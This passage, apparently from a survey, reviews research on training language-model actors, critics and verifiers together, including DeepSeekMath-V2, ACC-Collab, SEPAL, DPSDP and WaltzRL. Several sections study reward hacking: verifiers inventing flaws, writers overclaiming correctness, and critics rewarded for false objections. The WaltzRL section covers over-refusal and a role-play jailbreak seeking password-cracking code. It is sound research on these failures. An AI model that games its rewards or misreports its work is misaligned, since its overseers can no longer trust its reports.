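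### DeepSeekMath-V2: proofs instead of answers

An answer key is of little use for judging a proof, because the argument can be bad even when the statement being proved is known to be true. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek-AI built a proof writer and a proof verifier without an answer key in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A score of 1 meant complete and rigorous, 0.5 meant sound overall with minor errors or gaps, and 0 meant fatally flawed.

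The verifier reads a proof, lists any problems and gives a score. If it predicts s′ and the experts gave s, its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, provided it follows the required format. This leaves the same loophole as in Tango, because the verifier can report a nonexistent problem in a flawed proof and still receive the full reward if its score is right.

To close it, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier, a model that checks the verifier's analysis. Mathematicians rated a set of analyses on whether the alleged problems were real and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those ratings. The verifier's reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with invented reasons earned little. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before. However, because the verifier was trained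 to raise that rating, part of the increase may reflect the meta-verifier's biases rather than better analyses.

The proof writer trains on the finished verifier's scores. Shao and colleagues noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the writer's self-assessment part of its reward:

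R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment, again provided that the format is right. With the highest rating for m, the reward works out as follows:

| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
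| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A writer that can't find a proof gets more reward for reporting that than for presenting an invalid proof as valid, whereas the debate critics had the opposite incentive.

### Labels without people

Training alternates between the two roles over several long iterations, each starting with the verifier. The proof writer starts as a copy of the newly trained verifier. From the second iteration on, the verifier starts from a model that combines both skills, so the roles are stages of one model's training. As the writer improves, its errors become subtler, and the verifier needs fresh labelled proofs to keep catching them.

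At first, experts supplied these labels with help from the verifier's analyses. In the last two iterations, a program took over the labeling. It collects many independent analyses of each proof and has the meta-verifier check every alleged problem. If enough analyses with the lowest score pass this check, the proof receives that score. If the meta-verifier confirms none of the alleged problems, the proof receives a 1. The program discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. The method relies on the assumptions that checking an alleged error is easier than finding one and that repeated analyses are less likely to miss an error.

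Repeated checks don't help with an error that the verifier always misses. A proof with such an error gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to approve others like it. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but a later system shows that the risk is real. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) entered NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and describe the results in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. Their verifiers and a separate jury of models both estimated its total at about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from two proofs that earned one point each, which Moshkov and colleagues take as a sign that model verifiers share a blind spot. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with expert graders and found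 that even the best left considerable room for improvement.

### Does any comparison isolate joint training?

DeepSeekMath-V2's competition results, graded by human experts, were strong for 2025. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These scores depended on an extensive search. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

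On 91 easier problems, with one attempt per proof, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every branch of mathematics tested. However, its own verifier graded the proofs. This favours DeepSeekMath-V2, because its proof writer was trained to score well with such a verifier and the other two models were not.

None of these results isolates the effect of joint training. Shao and colleagues compare their finished model with other companies' models and with itself at different amounts of search. They don't report how well the proof writer does if the verifier stops learning after the first iteration, or how good the verifier becomes when trained on proofs from a frozen writer. The first comparison would be more informative, because all the later labelling is justified only if the verifier needs to keep up with the proof writer.

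Nemotron comes closest to a counterpart trained in only one role. Moshkov and colleagues largely copied DeepSeekMath-V2's reward but dropped the self-assessment term, and their reinforcement learning stage trained only proof writing. The system scored 30 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal, so a strong result is possible without alternating between the roles. But we can't tell from Nemotron what alternation would have added. It started from a different model than DeepSeekMath-V2 and was tested on a different year's problems, and its search also used a version that had learned both to write and to verify proofs by imitating DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro.

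## ACC-Collab: an actor and a critic trained for discussion, and a later re-test

Tango's verifier influences the solver only through the reward. In ACC-Collab (Estornell et al., ICLR 2025), the actor reads the critic's comments and revises its answer, both during training and afterwards. Each discussion has five rounds, so the actor revises its answer four times.

### Putting a value on each message

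A discussion contains five answers and four comments, but the answer key grades only the last answer. To train on the other messages, Estornell and colleagues give each message z a value:

r(z) = probability that the final answer is right, given the question and z

ACC-Collab estimates a message's value by running the next round several times from that message and counting how often the actor gets the answer right. Because the estimate covers only one round, it undervalues comments that help in later rounds.

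DPO also needs pairs of preferred and rejected messages. To get them, Estornell and colleagues have the model write one message naturally, one with the right answer in its prompt, and one with a wrong answer in its prompt. Their slides call the last two "hinted" and "anti-hinted". They could instead have sampled many messages and paired the most valuable with the least valuable, but a weak model rarely writes a good message on hard questions, and sampling until it does takes a lot of compute.

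If the hinted message is worth more than the natural one by at least a set margin, the two form a pair with the hinted message preferred. Otherwise, if the natural message is worth more than the anti-hinted one by at least that margin, those two form a pair with the natural message preferred. If neither gap is large enough, the example is discarded. The invented numbers below use a margin of 0.6 and ten trial runs per message.

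| Natural | Hinted | Anti-hinted | Training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 right | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Hinted preferred to natural |
| 8 of 10 right | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Natural preferred to anti-hinted |
| 5 of 10 right | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | None |

The researchers first freeze the untrained actor and train the critic. Then they freeze the trained critic, collect fresh pairs for the actor and train it to respond to that critic. One pass through both stages produces ACC-Collab, and two passes produce ACC-Collab+. Because DPO can widen the gap between preferred and rejected messages while making both less likely, the loss includes an extra term that directly raises the probability of preferred messages.

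After one pass, the critic has only ever advised the untrained actor. It doesn't learn from a trained actor's mistakes until the second pass.

### Each trained role with an untrained partner

Estornell and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B separately for each of five tests. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and SciQ and ARC cover science. The researchers also paired each trained actor with an untrained critic, and each trained critic with an untrained actor. The table shows accuracy after five rounds, averaged over the five tests.

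| System | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | All 15 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four untrained copies that read each other's answers | 75.1% | 70.0% | 70.6% | 71.9% |
| Trained actor, untrained critic | 78.7% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 75.1% |
| Untrained actor, trained critic | 76.9% | 74.1% | 71.6% | 74.2% |
| Both trained, one pass | 79.1% | 75.0% | 72.7% | 75.6% |
| Both trained, two passes | 79.4% | 78.5% | 72.7% | 76.9% |

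Training clearly helps, but training only one partner gives most of the benefit. After one pass, the pair with both partners trained beats the trained actor with an untrained critic by only half a point. It beats both of the pairs with one trained partner in nine of the 15 cells, and in three of those nine the margin is 0.1 points.

The second pass added another 1.2 points, nearly all from Mistral, which gained 8.2 points on BBH and 6.2 on MMLU. Gemma's average stayed the same. Six of the 15 results got worse, including Gemma's on BBH, which fell from 51.3% to 47.5%. Estornell and colleagues advise setting some questions aside to check whether more training is doing harm.

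In one case, Gemma on MMLU, the first training pass lowered accuracy. Four untrained copies scored 57.8%, the trained critic with an untrained actor 56.6%, the trained actor with an untrained critic 51.9%, and the trained pair 51.0%. Most of the drop evidently came from training the actor. A second pass raised the score to 55.5%, recovering only part of the loss. Llama had a milder problem on MMLU, where the trained pair scored 64.4% after one pass and each pair with only one trained model scored about 65%. On ARC, Llama's trained critic with an untrained actor scored 86.6%, slightly below the untrained copies' 87.4%.

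### Why splitting a pair is not the same as training one role

The researchers trained both roles in one scheme and separated them afterwards to form the split pairs, so these pairs are not the single-role conditions needed to isolate the effect of joint training.

This makes little difference for the critic, which trained with an untrained actor during the first pass and was also tested with one. The 74.2% is therefore close to what training only the critic would give.

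The actor, by contrast, learned to respond to a trained critic and was then paired with an untrained one. An actor trained with the untrained critic from the start might have scored higher than 75.1%, which could reduce or eliminate the full pair's half-point advantage.

The accuracy results also don't include an untrained actor paired with an untrained critic. If the four untrained copies stand in for that pair, training the actor adds 3.1 points, training the critic adds 2.3, and training both adds 3.7, which is well below the 5.4-point sum of the separate gains. The gains would add up exactly only if an untrained pair scored 73.7%, 1.8 points more than the four copies. That seems unlikely, because when Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-tested the method in *SEPAL*, the average scores of the two kinds of untrained team differed by only 0.3 points.

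The formula in the first section predicts a result below the sum when the actor's first attempts improve. On BoolQ, the trained actors did start out more accurate than the other methods, before the critic made any comments.

### A less agreeable critic

The actor's answers became more accurate with training, but Estornell and colleagues saw no notable change in how it wrote them. Before training, the critic tended to approve whatever the actor had written and add a supporting detail. Afterwards, it disagreed more often and at greater length.

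One example question is about a classic psychology experiment on people who go through a severe initiation to join a group. The actor wrongly answers that they found the group less interesting. The untrained critic agrees and adds that harsh initiations create a sense of exclusion. The trained critic argues for the correct answer, that they found the group more interesting, and suggests that shared hardship can strengthen attachment to a group.

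The trained critic is inconsistent, however. When the actor wrongly picks "a zygote" in a biology question, the critic agrees and explains why two of the other options are wrong. In a question about ancient sites, it calls the actor's reasoning correct and then argues for a different option.

In several of these examples, the critic argues for a specific answer instead of pointing out a flaw. The hints may have encouraged this, because a critic that knows the right answer can help the actor most by stating it. After training, the critic gets no hint, so it has to find the answer itself and works partly as a second solver. The paper doesn't test this interpretation.

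All the published examples also start from a wrong answer, so they can't show whether the critic now attacks right answers too, as debate critics learned to do. The team's higher accuracy suggests that the extra repairs outweigh any extra false alarms, but the paper doesn't count either.

The reward depends only on final answers, so training could have made the reasoning worse without anyone noticing. To check, the researchers had GPT-4o assess the steps in 500 discussions per team, all of which ended in the right answer. After one pass, the trained teams' reasoning scored higher than that of untrained actor–critic pairs in 12 of the 15 model–benchmark combinations. Mistral's score on BBH rose from 53.8% to 81.8%, while Llama's fell from 61.0% to 57.5%. The check did not cover discussions that ended in a wrong answer.

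### One trained leader with frozen partners

Two of ACC-Collab's lead researchers soon moved away from joint training because of the computation it requires. In *How to Train a Leader*, Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025) trained a single 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the leader, to read the answers of three frozen partner models and write its own. The partners then revise their answers after reading the leader's, and the exchange repeats. The leader is trained with a form of GRPO, with separate rewards for correct answers and correct format.

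The paper includes its own run of ACC-Collab, with MATH as a third test.

| System | MMLU | BBH | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained debate between copies of one model | 75.9% | 79.9% | 72.0% |
| ACC-Collab | 76.1% | 80.2% | 69.8% |
| Trained leader with Qwen, Llama and Gemma partners | 78.2% | 88.2% | 76.2% |
| Trained leader with three Qwen partners | 74.2% | 81.6% | 76.7% |
| Trained leader answering alone | 75.7% | 85.5% | 72.9% |

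In the re-test, ACC-Collab was hardly better than untrained debate on two tests and worse on MATH. The leader did much better than ACC-Collab, although only one model was trained. On BBH and MATH, the leader did much better than ACC-Collab even when answering alone.

This comparison doesn't show that joint training itself is worse, because the two systems differed in other ways too. The leader was trained with reinforcement learning and ACC-Collab with DPO, and the leader had three partners instead of one. The variety of those partners also mattered. When all three were copies of Qwen, the leader fell behind ACC-Collab on MMLU and kept only a small lead on BBH. Still, a jointly trained pair should have to match the leader's results, since a developer could put the same effort into training one model well.

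The training data can also be kept up to date while the partners stay frozen. The leader's BBH score rose from 88.2% to 92.0% when the researchers continued training it on answers that its partners had written after reading its earlier answers.

### SEPAL: three pairs that never see each other's work

Ren and colleagues kept ACC-Collab's rule for choosing training pairs and applied it to three actor–critic teams. One team answers directly, another bases its answer on relevant facts or passages, and the third solves the question and then checks the alternatives. The teams revise their answers separately, so one team's mistake can't spread to the others. The system takes a majority vote of the three final answers. If all three differ, it uses the direct team's answer.

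The researchers used the same five tests and five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, but trained only on MMLU questions. The actors first learned to imitate correct answers that the untrained model had written for their role. The critics skipped this step. The researchers then used DPO to train each critic while its actor stayed fixed, and then each actor while its new critic stayed fixed. They ran ten trial revisions for each message and set the margin at 0.6.

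A separate comparison adds components one at a time. In every version, the three teams vote on the final answer.

| Version | All five tests | MMLU | Other four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned actors, no feedback | 72.34% | 61.75% | 74.98% |
| With an untrained critic | 75.74% | 64.37% | 78.58% |
| With a trained critic | 76.30% | 65.11% | 79.10% |
| With a trained critic and the actor trained further | 76.31% | 65.99% | 78.89% |

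The untrained critic accounts for 3.40 of the 3.97 points gained. Training the critic adds another 0.57, and all five models improve. Training the actor further adds 0.01.

The two training steps also differ in how well they transfer to other tests. Training the critic raised accuracy by 0.74 points on MMLU and by 0.52 on the tests it hadn't trained for. Training the actor raised MMLU accuracy by 0.88 points, with a gain in every model, but lowered the average on the other tests by 0.21. Perhaps the critic learned to comment in a way that helps with many kinds of question, while the actor learned something more specific to MMLU.

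The critic-only step trains only one role, because the actor stayed fixed. SEPAL doesn't include the opposite case, a further-trained actor with an untrained critic. The actors had also already been fine-tuned, so SEPAL's starting point isn't untrained.

### Does the gain come from criticism?

The large gain from an untrained critic may come more from a second attempt than from the criticism. Ren and colleagues didn't test this directly by having the actors revise without a comment, but their baselines offer some evidence. An untrained actor and critic averaged 73.5%, no better than the 73.7% averaged by two untrained copies that read each other's answers instead of comments.

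The most striking case is Phi-4-mini on BoolQ, where a single answer from the untrained model was right 70.3% of the time. Two copies given each other's answers reached 84.2% without a critic, while an untrained actor–critic pair reached 80.4%. Phi's largest gain from revision in the three-team system, 14.5 points, was also on BoolQ.

Most of SEPAL's advantage over a single trained pair likewise seems to come from the vote among its three teams rather than from training. The full system scored 76.3%, and a single pair trained on the same MMLU questions scored 74.5%. On their own, the three teams averaged 74.1%, 74.4% and 74.7%, so specialising them hardly made them more accurate. The full system also uses three times as many model calls as the single pair. Three runs of the single pair followed by a vote might have done as well, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

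### Repairs and capitulations

After four revisions, 7.79% of all questions had gone from wrong to right and 4.07% from right to wrong, compared with the fully trained system's first answers. The teams corrected about 28% of their initial mistakes and changed nearly 6% of their initially right answers to wrong ones.

These figures measure changes in the result of the vote rather than in any one team's answer. They include every right decision that became wrong, even when a mistaken comment didn't cause the change, and exclude any team's change that the other two teams outvoted.

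The first revision raised average accuracy from 72.59% to 75.91%, which was 89% of the eventual gain. Over the next three revisions, repairs added 1.29 percentage points and capitulations removed 0.89, for a net gain of 0.40 points. These later revisions helped on BoolQ, where the total gain from revision grew from 5.68 to 6.91 points, but hurt on BBH, where it shrank from 4.02 to 3.33. Stopping after one revision would cut each team's messages from nine to three. Ren and colleagues suggest learning when to stop from questions set aside for that purpose.

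### What could reconcile the two papers

ACC-Collab and SEPAL are most comparable in the effect of training the actor once its critic is trained. This step raised average accuracy from 74.2% to 75.6% in ACC-Collab but made practically no difference in SEPAL.

The choice of training questions probably explains much of this. ACC-Collab trained and tested each pair on the same task. Training the actor added 5.1 points on BoolQ and 2.7 on BBH, two tasks that SEPAL's actors never trained on. But on MMLU, the only task both papers used for training, training the actor lowered accuracy in all three of ACC-Collab's models after one pass and raised it in all five of SEPAL's. The explanation remains untested, because Ren and colleagues did not train their teams on BoolQ or BBH.

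SEPAL also stops after one pass. In ACC-Collab, the second pass raised MMLU accuracy in every model, by 4.9 points on average. A critic adapts to a trained actor only in that second pass, so SEPAL leaves out the most joint part of the scheme. Whether a second pass would help SEPAL's teams is untested.

No one has tested whether SEPAL simply had too little data. Its DPO stages used 1,531 MMLU questions, and after filtering, some critics were trained on fewer than 300 preference pairs.

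The scores before feedback give little support to the idea that fine-tuning used up gains DPO would otherwise have produced. The vote of SEPAL's fine-tuned actors was right on 61.75% of MMLU questions, about the same as a single answer from the untrained models (61.79%). Fine-tuning could still have changed how the actors respond to comments. Without fine-tuning, the whole system scored 75.96%, but the researchers don't report its accuracy before the actor's DPO stage, so it's unclear how much DPO added in that case.

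The vote is another possible cause, since it may correct some of the same errors that training would have fixed. But it can't be the main cause, because even without a vote, SEPAL's single trained pair beat an untrained pair by only 1.0 point, compared with ACC-Collab's 3.7-point lead over four untrained copies.

Each SEPAL score comes from one run and has a sampling error of about 1.4 points on the 1,260 BBH questions. Several of the differences between versions are smaller than that, so they could be due to chance. Both papers cover only small models and questions with short answers that a program can grade, so neither settles how joint training would affect larger models or longer work.

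## MAPoRL and DPSDP: reinforcement learning for teams that discuss and revise

In ACC-Collab, one model writes the answers and another comments on them. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) drops this division. Every model answers the question, reads what the others wrote and revises its own answer, so each is both an actor and a critic.

The models answer independently, then discuss the question over several turns. A verifier scores how likely the answers are to be right. The reward combines this score with incentives for useful discussion, such as correcting another model or persuading it to accept a right answer. All the models learn from these rewards at the same time through reinforcement learning. Debate training also rewards persuasion, but its rewards are zero-sum.

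### Why a frozen partner may not teach collaboration

Park and colleagues use a simplified game to argue that a model trained with a frozen partner may never learn to collaborate. The model adapts to its partner's existing behavior, so if the partner ignores the messages it receives, the model gains little from explaining anything to it.

In an example with invented numbers, two players each choose whether to collaborate or work alone. Working alone earns 0.6. Collaborating earns 0.9 if the other player also collaborates and 0.4 if not. If the partner collaborates with probability q, collaborating earns 0.4 + 0.5q on average, which beats working alone only when q is above 0.4. If the frozen partner collaborates 20% of the time, the learner earns more alone (0.6 against 0.5), so training teaches it to stop collaborating.

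Training both players makes the better outcome possible, since each can respond to the other's improvement, but doesn't guarantee it. If both start at 20%, each gets more reward by working alone, and both may learn to collaborate less. A bonus of 0.15 for collaborating lowers the threshold to 0.1, so collaborating becomes the better choice even with the frozen partner. In this example, the bonus produces the effect that the argument attributes to joint training, so an experiment would have to vary the two separately.

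### What MAPoRL compared

According to the abstract, experiments show that training individual models alone is not enough for effective collaboration, but the only comparison with training one participant alone comes from a toy game. Park and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning to train one language model with a frozen partner, or to train one to answer by itself.

MAPoRL's language-model experiments mainly used Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model on grade-school mathematics and natural-language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). After discussion, jointly trained teams did better than both untrained models and models that had learned by imitation, including on kinds of task they had not trained on. Learning by imitation made performance worse.

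Neither baseline had the same training or rewards as the MAPoRL teams. The untrained models could write up to 600 tokens, compared with 300 for the trained ones, so longer answers can't explain the teams' advantage. But reinforcement learning might have improved each model's own answers just as much without a partner that was also learning.

The participants' prompts also include the verifier's scores, so a model could improve by adopting whichever answer scored higher, without assessing its partner's argument. This strategy would transfer to any new task where the verifier is accurate, which makes the transfer results weaker evidence of a general discussion skill than they seem.

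Other work counts against the strongest reading of the claim. The leader that Estornell, Ton and colleagues trained with frozen partners did much better than untrained debate on two of three tests. *AgentPO* also uses reinforcement learning to train one agent, the "Collaborator", in a fixed team. On mathematics problems, the team beat a role-assignment baseline by 1.8 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama actor and by 5.6 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. Training one participant can therefore improve a team, though joint training might improve it further.

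### DPSDP: an answer, a critique and a revision

Yuan and Xie (2025), in *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection*, return to separate actor and critic models. Their method, Direct Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (DPSDP), treats the exchange as a sequence of decisions in which the actor chooses a first answer, the critic chooses its feedback, and the actor chooses a revision. In principle, one can learn these decisions in reverse order, starting with how to revise well, then which feedback leads to good revisions, and finally which first answers to give.

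In the simplified, practical version, the starting models produce one answer, one critique and one revision for each problem. The program samples eight alternatives at each step. It grades first answers and revisions against the answer key, and grades a critique by whether the starting actor's next revision is right. It then picks at most one successful and one unsuccessful message from each set of eight and trains on the pair with DPO.

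In one published example, six equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches, make up a hexagon. The actor multiplies 21 by 6 and gets 126 inches for the hexagon's perimeter. The critic objects that this counts sides inside the hexagon, and the actor corrects its answer to 42.

The critic sees only the latest answer, and the actor sees that answer and its critique. Each revision therefore starts from the same kind of input as the first, so the team can revise for several rounds even though it trained on only one. Giving the models the full history lowered accuracy slightly on MATH 500, from 63.2% to 62.6% with Ministral and from 58.4% to 57.2% with Llama.

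Before this training, the models need to learn how to give feedback and revise answers. The actor and critic learned this from 381,000 examples produced by larger models. Without any training, revision could lower accuracy substantially. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Llama-3.1-8B got 83.4% right on the first attempt but only 67.0% by a vote that included four revisions.

### What the theorem guarantees

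Yuan and Xie prove that, under certain conditions, DPSDP comes close to the best possible team. In simplified form, the bound is

J(best) − J(trained) ≤ constant · H · √(C_S · C_A · ε)

Here J is the expected number of right answers in one exchange, and H is the number of messages. C_S measures how much more often the best team reaches some situation than the starting models do. C_A is the largest factor by which any team under consideration could raise the probability of a message from its starting value. ε is the error in what the trained models have learned about which messages lead to more right answers, measured on messages from the starting models.

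The guarantee requires that the starting models already produce, at least occasionally, every message the best team would need, and that training learn accurately which of those messages work. If the starting critic never makes a particular useful remark, the guarantee doesn't hold. Even when it holds, the bound can be very loose. If the best critic is 1,000 times as likely as the starting critic to make some remark, C_A is at least 1,000, and the bound is at least 32 times as large as with C_A equal to 1.

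The practical version also departs from the theorem by judging critiques on the starting actor's revisions instead of the trained actor's, which adds another error term. It probably keeps the trained models closer to the starting ones than the theorem's recommended setting would.

### Revision or voting?

The main result is for a team built on the 8-billion-parameter Ministral model and tested on MATH 500. Its first-attempt accuracy was 58.2%, and a majority vote over the first answer and four revisions reached 63.2%. Yuan and Xie also took votes over five independent first answers to find out how much of the gain came from voting.

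| Model and test | First answer | Vote of five independent answers | Vote of first answer and four revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, MATH 500 | 58.2% | 59.2% | 63.2% |
| Llama, MATH 500 | 55.8% | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| Ministral, GSM8K | 87.8% | 88.9% | 89.1% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.4% |

On MATH 500, voting alone added 1.0 point for Ministral, and revision with voting added 5.0. On GSM8K, revision was hardly better than voting. The comparison somewhat favours revision, which used five answers and four critiques per problem, while voting used only five answers. The scoring may also favour revision, because a problem counts as solved only if at least three of the five answers are right, and independent answers probably vary more than successive revisions.

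Ministral's first revision turned 7.8% of all answers from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong, raising accuracy from 58.2% to 62.0%. The same calculation gives 62.4%, 63.0% and 63.2% after the next three revisions. The fifth answer alone was therefore right as often as the vote, and three quarters of the gain came from the first revision. Six further revisions brought accuracy back to 62.0%.

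The first revision corrected about 19% of the wrong answers and made about 7% of the right ones wrong. The theory of repeated revision by Yang, Zhang and colleagues predicts that accuracy would eventually reach 73% if those rates stayed constant. But the second revision corrected only about 11% of the remaining wrong answers, probably because the first had already fixed the errors that the critic could detect.

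Much of the benefit doesn't depend on detailed critiques. Yuan and Xie also trained a team whose critic gives the actor only a right-or-wrong judgment of its answer. With Ministral, this team reached 62.0% on MATH 500, 1.2 points below the team with written critiques, and scored higher on GSM8K, at 90.4% against 89.1%. Yuan and Xie suspect that writing critiques leads the critic to overanalyse easy problems.

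### Two models or one, and together or in stages

Yuan and Xie repeated the training with a single model in both roles. The table gives the accuracy of the vote after four revisions.

| Test | Ministral, two models | Ministral, one model | Llama, two models | Llama, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH 500 | 63.2% | 59.6% | 58.4% | 54.8% |
| Olympiad Bench | 27.0% | 26.3% | 23.0% | 21.5% |
| GSM8K | 89.1% | 90.4% | 88.4% | 87.6% |
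| MMLU-Pro Math | 54.2% | 54.9% | 58.0% | 57.3% |

Two separate models did clearly better than one on MATH 500. Yuan and Xie write that a single model has a slight advantage on easier problems, perhaps because learning to criticise also helps it to answer. In these scores, a single Ministral model has that advantage, but a single Llama model does not. Two models also have twice as many parameters to train, so specialisation may not fully explain their lead.

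DPSDP trains the critic on the starting actor's revisions and the actor on the starting critic's feedback, so neither model learns from the other's improved behaviour. It therefore resembles the fifth system in the first section, in which the roles train separately before working together, although Yuan and Xie describe DPSDP as joint training.

An additional experiment, which used Llama and a smaller set of problems, comes closer to joint training. Yuan and Xie trained the actor to revise, then trained the critic on that actor's revisions, and finally trained the actor to give first answers.

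| Training | First answer | Vote after four revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both roles from the starting models' data | 54.4% | 55.2% |
| Stage 1: actor learns to revise | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| Stage 2: critic learns from the trained actor's revisions | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| Stage 3: actor learns better first answers | 52.6% | 54.2% |

The first stage is closest to a single-role condition because the critic had received only preliminary training. Adapting the critic to the improved actor changed the result by one problem out of 500. The staged system solved five fewer problems than the simpler one. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but they provide no evidence that a critic benefits from training with an up-to-date actor. DPSDP has no matching critic-only condition, so each role's separate contribution remains unknown.

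### Who earned the reward?

When a team shares one reward, the training method has to assign credit to each participant. Suppose a critic makes a false objection, the actor ignores it, and the final answer is right. If both receive the full reward, the critic learns to make more false objections. A participant can also contribute nothing and still be rewarded for its partner's work.

*Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting with models that work in parallel. In its coding task, one model writes a helper function while another writes the main program, and neither sees the other's current work. The combined code runs as a single program and earns a single reward.

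Here "critic" has the older technical sense from the first section, a network that only predicts reward and that developers can remove after training. Both code-writing models are actors, so this "actor–critic" team has no critic in the sense used for ACC-Collab and DPSDP.

Let V(h) be the predicted future reward after the exchange h. After a turn that earns reward r and leads to the longer exchange h′, the training signal is

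δ = r + γ · V(h′) − V(h)

where γ sets the weight of future reward. If a turn earns nothing yet but raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.8, then δ is +0.3 when γ is 1. The team gets credit for a good turn without waiting for the end of the task.

Liu and colleagues compared one central estimator, which receives every model's history, with separate estimators that each receive only one model's history. Predicting is harder for a separate estimator because its predictions go out of date as the other models change. The third method, MAGRPO, has no estimator and compares groups of sampled attempts, as GRPO does.

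| Training | Programming tests passed | Overlap with target structure in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|
| MAGRPO, no estimator | 74.3% | 50.6% |
| Separate estimators | 59.1% | 44.6% |
| One central estimator | 75.2% | 68.5% |

The central estimator helped most in Minecraft, where the models had four turns. In the coding task it needed about 2,000 training steps to stabilise, compared with 5,000 for MAGRPO, but the full run took 11.1 GPU-hours, compared with MAGRPO's 4.5. The scores are averages over five runs, but the test sets were small, with 16 programming problems and two Minecraft structures.

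Even the central estimator solves only part of the credit problem. It shows which turns went well, but every model receives the same δ for a given turn. If the main program succeeds by working around a broken helper function, the model that wrote the helper still gets credit.

A more direct approach is to ask what would have happened without a participant's contribution. For a critic and an actor, subtracting that result from the actual one gives the critic's credit:

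| Answer without the critique | Answer with the critique | Shared reward | Critic's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The critic now gains credit for repairs, loses credit for capitulations and gets none for objections that made no difference. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) extends this idea to larger teams with Shapley values, which average a participant's contribution over the possible combinations of teammates. Ten participants can form 1,024 combinations, and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues that such calculations often take too much computation. It proposes estimates that take less computation and need little or no extra text from the models.

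Removing a participant may also change how the others respond, because the conversation now has a gap in it. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) instead keeps the conversation up to a certain point, samples several messages from one participant, and continues each version to the final reward. DPSDP does much the same for its critic when it compares eight critiques of one answer. But it appears to judge each critique by a single revision, so a good critique can score poorly by chance. ACC-Collab and SEPAL reduce this risk by running several revisions per message.

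Even with accurate credit, the update can go wrong if it compares every participant's rewards with the same average. Suppose critics earn 0.8 on average and actors earn 0.4. Against a common average of 0.6, a typical critique looks good and a typical answer looks bad, regardless of their quality. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), this mismatch makes training unstable, and the fix is to compare each participant's rewards only with that participant's other rewards, as Wells and colleagues did in their debates.

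## WaltzRL: a safety reviewer trained with the model it advises

A simple way to reward a critic separately from the actor is to measure how much the actor's answer improves after the critic's advice. In *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta and Johns Hopkins University used this approach to train a safety reviewer, in a method they call WaltzRL.

The actor is a conversation model. It may help with a dangerous request disguised as, for instance, role play, or it may refuse to answer a harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to steal someone's heart. The usual defence is a safeguard model, a classifier that replaces any answer it flags as unsafe with a refusal. It can't correct a needless refusal, and it discards a long, useful answer because of one risky passage.

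WaltzRL's critic, called the feedback model, reads the user's prompt and the conversation model's answer, writes out its reasoning, labels the answer as unsafe, needlessly refusing or neither, and writes advice. If it finds neither fault, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise, the conversation model reads the advice, but not the labels or reasoning, and revises its answer. The method allows several rounds of revision, but the experiments used at most one.

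In one published example, a user asks for legitimate ways to disguise the source of income, and the conversation model refuses. The feedback model labels this a needless refusal and suggests discussing blind trusts and offshore accounts in general terms, and the revised answer does so. In another, a user asks for password-cracking code on behalf of a character from a television series, and the conversation model writes it. The feedback model labels the answer unsafe and points out that history and analysis are still allowed. The revised answer omits the code and explains how such attacks developed and how to defend against them.

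### Rewarding useful advice

The conversation model earns 1 for an answer that is neither unsafe nor a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The judge is WildGuard, a language model that classifies answers as harmful or as refusals. Write Δ for the revised answer's reward minus the first answer's. The feedback model's reward is

R = 0.65 · Δ · L + 0.25 · L + 0.10 · F

where L is 1 if both of its labels (unsafe, needlessly refusing) match the judge's and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 if its output has the required format. If there is no revision, Δ is 0. The second stage of training drops the middle term. The table works out the reward for five cases, all in the right format. The last column shows the reward with both label terms removed, leaving 0.65 · Δ + 0.10 · F.

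| First answer and its label | After the advice | Δ | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | No label terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal, labelled correctly | Helpful answer | +1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
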